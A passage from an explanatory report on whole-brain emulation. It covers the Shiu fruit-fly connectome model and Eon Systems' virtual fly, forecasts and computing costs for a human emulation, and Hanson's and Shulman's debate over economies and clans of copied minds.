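Suppose one neuron makes 20 excitatory synapses onto another. A single spike adds 5.5 millivolts to g, but g decays faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 0.9 millivolts, peaking about nine milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so making a resting neuron fire would take about 160 such synapses active at once, or fewer receiving several spikes in quick succession.

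The sign of w depends on the sending neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. Electron microscope images do not identify the chemical directly, so Shiu and colleagues used another team's software, which predicts it from the appearance of each synapse. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its sending sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. About 7 per cent of neurons probably release the neuromodulators dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which the model treats as simple excitation.

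All the model's neurons have the same threshold, leak and recovery time, whatever their shape or type. Most of the values came from earlier recordings and models. The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one motor neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model leaves out hunger and direct electrical links between cells. It also has no plasticity, so it cannot learn. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, unlike many neurons in a real brain.

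### From sugar to the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart it feeds through. Taste neurons on the legs and the tip of the proboscis send signals into the lower part of the brain. Several kinds of neuron relay these signals, including one called Roundup, which connects to the motor neuron MN9. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head and recorded the response over one simulated second, repeating each run 30 times. When they stimulated the neurons at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 spikes a second, 455 responded, including MN9, though this was still a tiny part of the brain. The MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

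The team then activated the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to see which could drive MN9 without sugar. They also silenced each one while the sugar neurons were firing, to see which ones MN9 depended on. In the model, 47 neurons could drive MN9, and 14 of those were also necessary for its response to sugar. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make the proboscis extend. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar and that eight would activate MN9. It also identified three of the five types that real flies need for the behaviour.

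Some of the mistakes have likely explanations. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis. Phantom appears to inhibit a second neuron, Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, so activating Phantom should reduce the inhibition of Roundup. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, is important in real flies, but it had no role in extending the proboscis in the model. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical messengers, the effect was the same as silencing Usnea. The wiring map contains no direct information about neuropeptides.

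The team shuffled the connection strengths at random to check whether the detailed wiring mattered. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

The model also made predictions that nobody could have read off the map by eye. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, but not enough to overcome strong sugar, and experiments on live flies confirmed both points. Researchers had previously suggested that these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate the cell, although the counts alone suggest that both should. The  other group apparently has less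 effect because it also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its input. Recordings from live flies matched the prediction, but the team has not yet tested the explanation.

### What the 91 per cent measures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent were correct. The predictions concern taste and antennal grooming, and most are yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a cell type will activate MN9. The figure does not measure how closely the model matches a fly's behaviour or brain-wide activity.

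The choice of tests also makes the score look better. In 106 of them, the researchers used light to activate one type of neuron at a time in live flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did, so the model was right in 101 of the 106 tests. But because only 14 types moved the proboscis, someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Without these 106 tests, the model's accuracy falls to 84 per cent. That is still impressive for a model with one tuned number, and finding ten of the 14 active types is a better sign of its quality than the overall percentage.

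### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The chief executive announced it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), where he claimed "91% behavior accuracy". He took that figure from the 2024 paper, which had not tested the new system. He acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned its body.

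Eon's engineers gave a more careful account two days later, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). They had combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The system runs in a loop:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
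2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few chosen output neurons and converts their activity into commands for the body.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the commands come from descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them, but Eon used only a handful, which it compared to the steering wheel, accelerator and brake of a car. Since the model has no nerve cord, software for the body had to turn each command into movement.

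| Behaviour | Signal from the brain model | What the body software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | oDN1 sets the forward speed | the gait and the coordination of six legs |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction | the leg movements that turn the body |
| Grooming | antennal descending neurons start it | the strokes of the forelegs |
| Feeding | MN9 starts it | the movement of the proboscis |

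Eon also fed activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system into the brain, but admitted that this input was "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

Accounts differ on how Eon joined the brain to the body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error to raise a score. Eon says it slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly walking controllers, which had learned by imitating real flies, and chose the links between brain and controllers by hand. It mentions reinforcement learning as another way to set those links, and as the method behind a different virtual fly, which Eon did not use. Eon's account is probably more reliable, but outsiders have little to check it against. *Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"),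 an overview in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October.

On either account, the lifelike walking in the video reveals little about the brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies without a wiring map, controlled by an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies. A few lines of code would produce much the same video as Eon's by making the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk towards food. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, similarly argues that a body with built-in skills can turn even random signals into something that looks like behaviour.

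The brain model does determine which behaviour the fly performs. Sugar leads to feeding and dust to grooming because of connections in the map, as Shiu and colleagues had shown before anyone attached a body. Eon could test how much these connections matter by shuffling them inside its loop, but its account reports no such test. Judging by the 2024 experiment, a shuffled brain would usually fail to start feeding, but the fly would still walk convincingly whenever something activated oDN1.

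### The digital sphinx

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington put a simulated worm brain in a simulated fly body to show how misleading good movement can be (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026, *The digital sphinx*). They started with the 302-neuron connectome of *C. elegans*. The group had begun the project before Eon's video appeared and released a preprint about two weeks after it.

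The virtual fly body had 148 sensors that measured the position and movement of its legs and trunk. The team mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron does in a real worm. Activity then spread through the worm's network according to its synapse counts and transmitters. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The team trained only this artificial network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

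The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the worm's connectome only supplied varied activity that the trained network could turn into walking. They argued that an emulation must preserve the biological meaning of its parts, and that realistic behaviour does not show that it does so.

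Their argument would be stronger if they had tested their claim that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Reviewers for the journal eLife asked for this test or one with a shuffled worm connectome. Two reviewers also noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic. The trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits, in which case the worm's wiring was not entirely irrelevant. The method might also fail for a task such as navigating by sight. Even so, one example is enough to show that a body can move naturally when another animal's wiring controls it.

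The experiment only partly resembles Eon's fly. Brunton's team trained a network to produce the movement of every leg, while Eon passed a few commands to ready-made controllers. In both cases most of the skill comes from outside the connectome. But a trained model can still be meaningful. The visual model that Eon borrowed, by Lappalainen and colleagues, combines the fly's wiring with training on a motion-detection task, and it predicted the activity of real neurons in recordings the team had not used to build it. Brunton's team had no comparable check, since nobody expects a worm's neurons to behave like a fly's.

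### The case for imperfect emulations

Shiu accepted some of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg claimed much more when he called it "a real uploaded animal". Shiu added the company had wanted to show that the field was exciting and no longer science fiction.

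There is also a scientific case for building crude models early. A network of identical, simplified neurons reproduced several of a fly's responses, when it could easily have reproduced none. This suggests, as Andregg argued, that much of the important information lies in the wiring and less in the details of each cell. Because brains cope with their own noise, they may also tolerate a modeller's errors. On this view, it makes sense to assemble the whole system first and use its failures to find out which omissions matter.

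The model in the 2024 paper tolerated changes in synapse strength better than a mistake about which synapses excite and which inhibit. Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30 per cent weaker, adjusted the strength of the sensory input to compensate, and found that the model was still right on 85 per cent of the tests. When they made every synapse 30 per cent stronger, again adjusting the input, it was right on 88 per cent. But when they treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

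Errors of that second kind are the main objection to relying on robustness, because a mistake about one chemical affects every circuit that uses it, while random mistakes in thousands of neurons may cancel out. A tenth of a milligram of LSD transforms a person's perception while leaving the wiring in place. A model with a comparable error might pass every test that did not involve that chemical.

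Work on worms shows that a smaller brain, though easier to map, is not necessarily easier to model. Modellers have had a worm connectome since 1986. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and Brunton's team borrowed its method of setting connection strengths. But nobody has produced a worm emulation that the field accepts, and one of the sphinx paper's reviewers called the earlier worm models largely unsatisfying. Most worm neurons do not produce spikes, so Shiu's equation would not suit them. Recordings also show that the wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through a worm, partly because its neurons signal with chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

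### How to tell whether a fly has been emulated

A convincing test would examine the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests testing the fly's internal compass. A real fly tracks its direction with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns. An emulated fly should show the same moving patch without being programmed to. This test seems feasible, because an earlier integrate-and-fire model of that circuit reproduced the moving patch.

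The foundation also asks whether a model's responses change with the animal's internal state. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Shiu's model can't pass this test, because it always responds as if the fly were in the same condition.

Whatever modellers measure, they should commit to predictions about stimuli and silenced neurons not used to build the model, as Троицкий вариант recommends. They should also run the same tests on a network with shuffled connections, because a test on which the shuffled network does as well gives no evidence about the map.

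Google and its collaborators have released a preliminary dataset that combines a recording of a larval zebrafish's brain activity with a wiring map of the same brain, according to Januszewski and Jain. A modeller could build a model of the brain from the map and check whether its neurons behave like the recorded ones. No such dataset exists yet for a whole adult fly.

Memory would be the hardest test. Flies can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. Experimenters could train some flies to avoid one smell and some to avoid another, map their brains, and give the maps to modellers without saying which fly had learned what. Each emulation should then avoid the smell that its fly had learned to avoid. With five flies, the chance of getting all of them right by guessing would be about 3 per cent. Proofreading those five nervous systems at the same rate as the male map would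 take 220 person-years.

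## When a human emulation could arrive and what it would cost to run

Any date for a human emulation depends on several steps that no one has taken. For example, nobody has yet shown that a model of a fly can remember what the fly learned. Forecasters have offered dates, but not all for the same achievement. The easiest is a generic human brain that behaves plausibly for a few seconds or minutes. Its synapses can stay fixed, and its wiring need not match any particular person's. The hardest is a copy of one person that keeps learning and stays recognisably the same for years, which requires that person's own wiring and accurate rules for how synapses change.

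### What the forecasts count as success

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated when one human brain could first be emulated in real time. He assumed that this needs powerful enough hardware, a working scanner and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a program, and that it happens when the last of these is ready. He generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for each requirement. The level of detail needed varied around the consensus of the 2007 workshop, the hardware budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion, and serious work on scanning began at some point within 30 years.

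In Sandberg's model, the median date for a human emulation was 2064, with half the dates between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4 per cent before 2040. These figures exclude the 20 per cent of runs in which hardware never became good enough. Including them lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent. When Sandberg used older data on computing power per dollar, the median was earlier, at 2059, but 51 per cent of the runs failed, so the overall chance never reached one half. He warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

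Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years, a convincing mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls this timetable optimistic and says the mouse could cost ten times as much and take another ten years, while the human could take another 20 to 50 years, until as late as the late 2090s. His budget for the human looks low unless mapping gets much cheaper, because he puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion with today's equipment.

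In a May 2026 article for the Allen Institute, Muir gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". The article presents the findings of the 2025 report, which Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

| Forecast | Date for a human brain | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
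| Sandberg, 2014 | median 2064, if ever | one scanned brain running in real time |
| Schons, 2026 | late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | a generic brain, built from many people's data |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | a few decades away | a model that behaves as a brain does for the same reasons |

None of these estimates gives a date for a lasting copy of a particular person. Sandberg's comes closest because it starts from a scan of a single brain, but his model includes no check that the copy stays like the original.

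Some projects with nearer deadlines aim for something other than emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford scientists plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. A model that learns to predict brain recordings is a simulation rather than an emulation unless its inner workings also match the brain's, so finishing the Stanford model would not fulfil any of the forecasts in the table.

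### The largest simulations so far

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, though not the neurons of any actual brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple kind in Shiu's fly model, on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time applies to the busiest case. By Schons's account, the team simulated about five minutes of activity.

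The wiring came from MRI scans of the paper's corresponding author. Such scans show roughly how strongly brain regions connect to each other, and software then drew the individual connections at random to match those strengths. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, against common estimates of 100 to 170 trillion for a real brain. It had no learning and no delays between neurons, and it left out most types of receptor and ion channel. It also advanced in one-millisecond steps, and within one second the neurons' voltages differed by about 5 per cent from those calculated with a much finer step.

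Lu and colleagues tuned the model until it reproduced the blood-oxygen signals from one author's brain at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. To test it on a task, they recorded his brain activity while he looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, then fed the activity of his visual cortex into the model and simulated the rest of the brain. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. Even the close match at rest can't confirm that the model captures what each neuron is doing, because the signals barely depend on the number of neurons. The team did the tuning on a network of 200 million neurons, about 430 times smaller than a brain, and found that larger networks gave much the same signals.

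A newer simulation has more synapses. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, used the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen to run 86 billion simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses. They left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. The wiring is random, so instead of storing the synapses, the software can regenerate each neuron's connections from a seed number whenever the neuron fires. In tests on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index together cut memory use by 78 per cent. No seed number would regenerate a real person's connections, so an emulation would have to store them.

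Simulating neurons in more detail drastically reduces how many can be simulated. Feng and colleagues mention a mouse cortex simulation that used 145,728 computing nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to model nine million biophysically detailed neurons. The human-scale runs had about 9,600 times as many neurons.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. Their test runs used at most 1,024 GPUs on a different machine. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the physicist Thomas Nowotny accepted that researchers may manage simulations the size of a brain but added that "we can't make simulations of the brain".

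### How many chips one person would need

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a moderately detailed model that makes a reasonable basis for costs. Each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse weakens or strengthens briefly after use. The program updates everything 10,000 times a second, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the arithmetic comes to:

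Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation, which totals about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 chip can do 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, so emulating one person in real time would take about 209,000 chips.

The report suggests that a cluster like Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips, could run a human brain emulation. Its theoretical speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough for seven, but the chips reach that speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, as AI models do. Because a brain's connections are sparse and irregular, an emulation would run at the chips' slower, ordinary speed, at which Colossus could run less than half of one brain.

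Even 209,000 chips would be idle most of the time because they couldn't read data from memory fast enough. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the synapses that fast would take nine million chips.

But most of that computation is unnecessary, because nothing happens at most synapses in any given 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and calculates in a single step how much the synapse has recovered since the previous spike. At one spike a second, the work per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to about 100. The neurons still need constant updating, so the overall reduction is much smaller, perhaps 10- to 50-fold once the overhead of delivering spikes between chips is included. Long-term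 learning would roughly double the original workload. With learning included, a 25-fold reduction, and lower-precision numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, the arithmetic would need about 9,000 chips.

Memory now sets the limit, since a silent synapse still has to be stored. Estimates of the total run from 3 to 5 petabytes, the higher figure including the extra variables for learning. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that is 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Getting down to 20,000, a common central estimate, means squeezing everything into 1.6 petabytes:

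| What the chips store | Memory | Chips | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses, with variables for learning | 5 PB | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| The same, with less precise numbers | 3.5 PB | about 44,000 | $88,000 |
| Less than half of the synapses | 1.6 PB | 20,000 | $40,000 |

The last row assumes that programmers can delete more than half of a person's synapses, starting with the weakest, without changing the person. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Until someone does, $88,000 an hour is a safer figure than $40,000. Even that may be too low, because the variables for learning might need full precision.

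Schons also estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 GPUs, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons. His figures imply that each chip performs about 500 trillion operations a second, more than seven times the H100's ordinary speed, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

All these totals depend on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, and the moderate model leaves out neuromodulators and every cell that isn't a neuron. If the moderate model is detailed enough, sufficient hardware may already exist. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has a speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Such machines typically cost about $600 million, which is within Sandberg's budget. El Capitan could in theory hold every synapse, but large brain simulations use very little of a machine's theoretical speed. LineShine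 reached 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the CerebroSim run, about 1 per cent of its nodes' peak speed.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of Sandberg's runs, but if it were plentiful early, another requirement would come last. He pointed out that if that requirement is neuroscience, a breakthrough can be sudden, after a long period in which outsiders see no progress, and there may already be enough computers to run many copies.

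### How fast an emulation could run

Each update covers 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time, and the chips have to finish one update before they start the next. They have 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) per update when running in real time, and 100/N microseconds when running N times faster.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per update, so a chip doing 130 trillion low-precision operations a second needs about 11 microseconds to update its neurons. Running at five times real time allows 20 microseconds per update, which leaves nine for synapses and messages. Running at ten times real time allows only ten microseconds, which is too short to update even the neurons.

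This limit applies to a particular number of chips. Doubling that number would halve the work each chip does, at twice the cost, until communication took up most of the time. A message between two of LineShine's nodes takes at least 1.07 microseconds, which is longer than an entire update can take at a hundred times real time. Spikes in the simulated brain take time to reach distant neurons, so messages can travel between nodes during that delay. CerebroSim relies on this, but some connections are too fast to leave any spare time.

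In Bostrom's example, an emulation running at 10,000 times real time writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, each update would last ten nanoseconds. Light travels only three metres in that time, so chips spread across a data centre could not stay synchronised.

Existing simulations suggest that even running in real time is ambitious. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex on 32 older GPUs, and each simulated second took 15 seconds. Each chip handled about 760 million synapses. In the 20,000-chip emulation, each chip would have to handle about four billion in real time, even after the deletions. That is roughly 80 times as much work per chip per second, with more complicated neurons. Newer chips will provide some of the improvement, but better software would have to provide the rest.

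### The price of an hour's thought

If the chips cost $40,000 an hour, an emulation running in real time would cost the same per hour of thought, or about $350 million a year. If the same chips ran it at five times real time, each hour of thought would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs around $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person it copies.

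AI systems are cheaper still. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a leading model in 2026 writes it for less than ten cents. An emulation that spent three hours on it in real time would cost $120,000. This comparison favours the model, because its memo may be worse and it may produce many more tokens while reasoning, but even a thousand times as many tokens would cost less than $100. The same 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each, or 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

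The supply of chips is also limited. AI 2027, a detailed forecast of AI development, projected a world total of about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One per cent of that total would run 20 emulations.

Nobody will run a human emulation at 2026 prices, though. The fastest supercomputers had 540 times as much memory in 2024 as in 2004. If memory per dollar grew at that rate, the cost of an emulation would fall from $40,000 an hour to $200 in about 17 years, before Schons expects the first one. This is probably too hopeful, since part of the growth came from building bigger machines. Still, an emulation might eventually cost no more than a human worker. AI systems would also benefit from cheaper hardware, and their developers have more freedom to redesign them to need less of it than the makers of a faithful copy of a brain do.

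Compression could bring the cost down sooner. Engineers would train a smaller neural network to do what the emulation does. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. That is 14,000 times less than the moderate model needs before any savings, and it would take 15 H100s, which together would cost $30 an hour. At that price, an emulation could compete with human workers immediately.

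However, Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to do the brain's work, and software can do that work without copying anyone. If the smaller network learns only from the emulation's behaviour, it is a simulation, with the same weakness as a language model trained on a diary. Training it on the activity of each brain region would preserve more. A few seconds of behaviour would probably be fairly cheap to imitate. To learn how someone's beliefs and memories change over several years, the network might need training data from years of the emulation's own time, and each of those years would cost $350 million to run in real time.

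### Would emulation come after advanced AI?

The markets and computing trends that Sarma and colleagues reviewed point to artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, ten years or more before Schons's date for a human emulation. But the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, about when Schons hopes for the first human emulation. The two could arrive together if AI progress is slow and brain research goes well.

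Brain emulation research is tiny compared with AI, and more money would help it. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and even Schons's budget for a human emulation is a small fraction of that. But his dates already assume money that nobody has committed, including about $100 million for the fly or fish. Further funding could buy more microscopes and let several laboratories try different methods at once. It would do less to speed up steps that depend on earlier results, because researchers need results from small animals to know which molecules to label in a mouse, and results from mice before they cut up a human brain.

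Advanced AI would make a bigger difference. It could take over the tracing of neurons, write better simulation software and choose the most informative experiments. Schons doubts that these gains would multiply, because the work is a long chain of physical steps and any of them can fail. Even with very capable AI, some of those steps have a minimum length:

1. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, so each round of experiments on how synapses change lasts at least that long.
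2. Researchers would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first. A two-month cycle of building and testing would be fast.
3. Preparing a human brain takes several weeks. Imaging it takes a year with 16,000 of the proposed faster microscopes, or three months with 64,000.

If everything worked the first time, these steps would take a little over half a year in total. They would more likely take a year or more, and the experiments on synapses could take much longer. Each measurement destroys the neuron and costs perhaps $30 to $100. Including equipment, a million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many would be needed. Simulating the molecules in a synapse could replace some of this work. AI could speed up these simulations by finding better algorithms, but at present they are extremely slow. Bartol and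 colleagues (2025) needed ten days on one supercomputer node to simulate ten seconds of a single chemical process in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms.

A lasting copy of one person would take even longer, because errors in how it learns might show only after months. If the copy ran at five times real time, observing a year of its life would take about ten weeks.

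Advanced AI would therefore probably bring emulation forward. If advanced AI arrived in 2035, the first human emulation might follow in 2036 or 2037, about a decade before Schons's date, but emulation would then come after AI. For emulation to come first, researchers would have to emulate the fly and mouse brains quickly with existing tools, while AI progress stalled or governments halted it, probably for more than a decade.

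## If emulated people came before artificial superintelligence

Advanced AI will probably arrive before a human emulation, but some researchers have argued for trying to reverse the order. A copied person would start with human values, which nobody knows how to give reliably to software built from scratch. Anna Salamon made an early version of this case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She did not think a world of emulations would last, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones, but she hoped they would also design it more safely. Whether they would depends on how people and societies change once minds can be copied as easily as files.

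### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) described a society in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. An employer trains one emulation for a job and copies it a million times. Each copy starts with the same memories and skills, then has its own experiences. Because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines, Hanson expected the economy to double every few weeks.

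Wages would fall as people made more copies of skilled emulations. Suppose the hardware for one emulation rents for $10 an hour and a skilled copy earns $100. Anyone allowed to make another copy can profit by doing so, and each new copy adds to the supply of labour. Hanson estimated that almost all wages would end up within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which in this example means no more than $40. He thought scans of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds would create enough competition for this.

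In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. The argument also depends on hardware costing less than a human wage, which is far from true at 2026 prices.

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Much of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but employers would lose whatever the spurs learned. Hanson thought emulations would see the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember rather than as a death. Biological humans would live comfortably on the margins, presumably from property, since few could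 earn a wage.

Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived, which would leave plenty of work for emulated people. His assumption now looks very unlikely to hold, because AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how people usually behave, yet says employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, ordinary psychology would be a poor guide to the emulated population. Such workers might cause their employers little trouble, but they would also be useful to an employer with terrible aims.

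### Would copies stay loyal to one another?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour clans of emulations willing to die for the group, which he called superorganisms. A superorganism could store a copy of a worker at peak concentration, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. It could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to survive would resist this treatment. But if wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid them for computers.

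Copying someone's values does not by itself produce this loyalty. If a woman cares most about her own survival, each of her copies will care most about its own, and they may fight over the same computer. A superorganism has to start with someone unusual. Shulman suggested people who care more about the continuation of their memories and character than about any particular body, or people who would die for a cause, as some soldiers do. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The survey did not cover whether a person should die for a copy that exists alongside her.

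Shulman also argued that a selfish person would have a reason to want copies who are loyal to each other. Suppose A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both. A's wishes are most likely to come true if B and C also care equally about both, so A has a reason to train herself to feel that way before the copying. But the training would have to be strong enough to hold when B learns that only one of them can keep running.

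Copies that start out loyal may not stay loyal, because they will have different experiences. A copy who spends a year guarding prisoners, for example, may come to sympathise with them. Shulman's solution is to delete each copy after a limited time, before its values can change, and restart from the same saved state.

Restarting copies from a single template works for short tasks. But Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs back into one mind. A clan that kept restarting from the same template would lose much of what its members learned, and would innovate less. Shulman allows for saving new states after a copy has learned something useful, but each would also preserve any change in loyalty that came with the learning, so the clan would have to test every new version.

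Copies are easier to test than ordinary people. Shulman proposed psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and a result for one copy is good evidence about any other copy in the same state. But identical copies also share their weaknesses. If an outsider finds words that persuade one guard to open a door, the same words will probably work on all the other copies.

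Hanson doubted that emulations would need such strong loyalty. Teams and firms share values more than nations do, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits, especially since emulations could agree, before they were copied, on when their lives would end. He accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but saw no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

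But contracts of this kind need enforcement. A copy due for deletion has a strong reason to escape, and if it does, it can found a new clan of copies that also know how to escape. Whoever enforces the contracts will want police who can't be bribed, and the obvious candidates are copies that restart from a trusted state every morning.

Hanson's objection is strongest for research and other long, varied work, in which a reset destroys most of the value. It is weaker for guarding, inspecting and policing, which consist of shorter and more repetitive tasks. So even if superorganisms never dominate the economy, they could be dangerous in government. Shulman imagined a police force with one loyal copy for every other resident, which could uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

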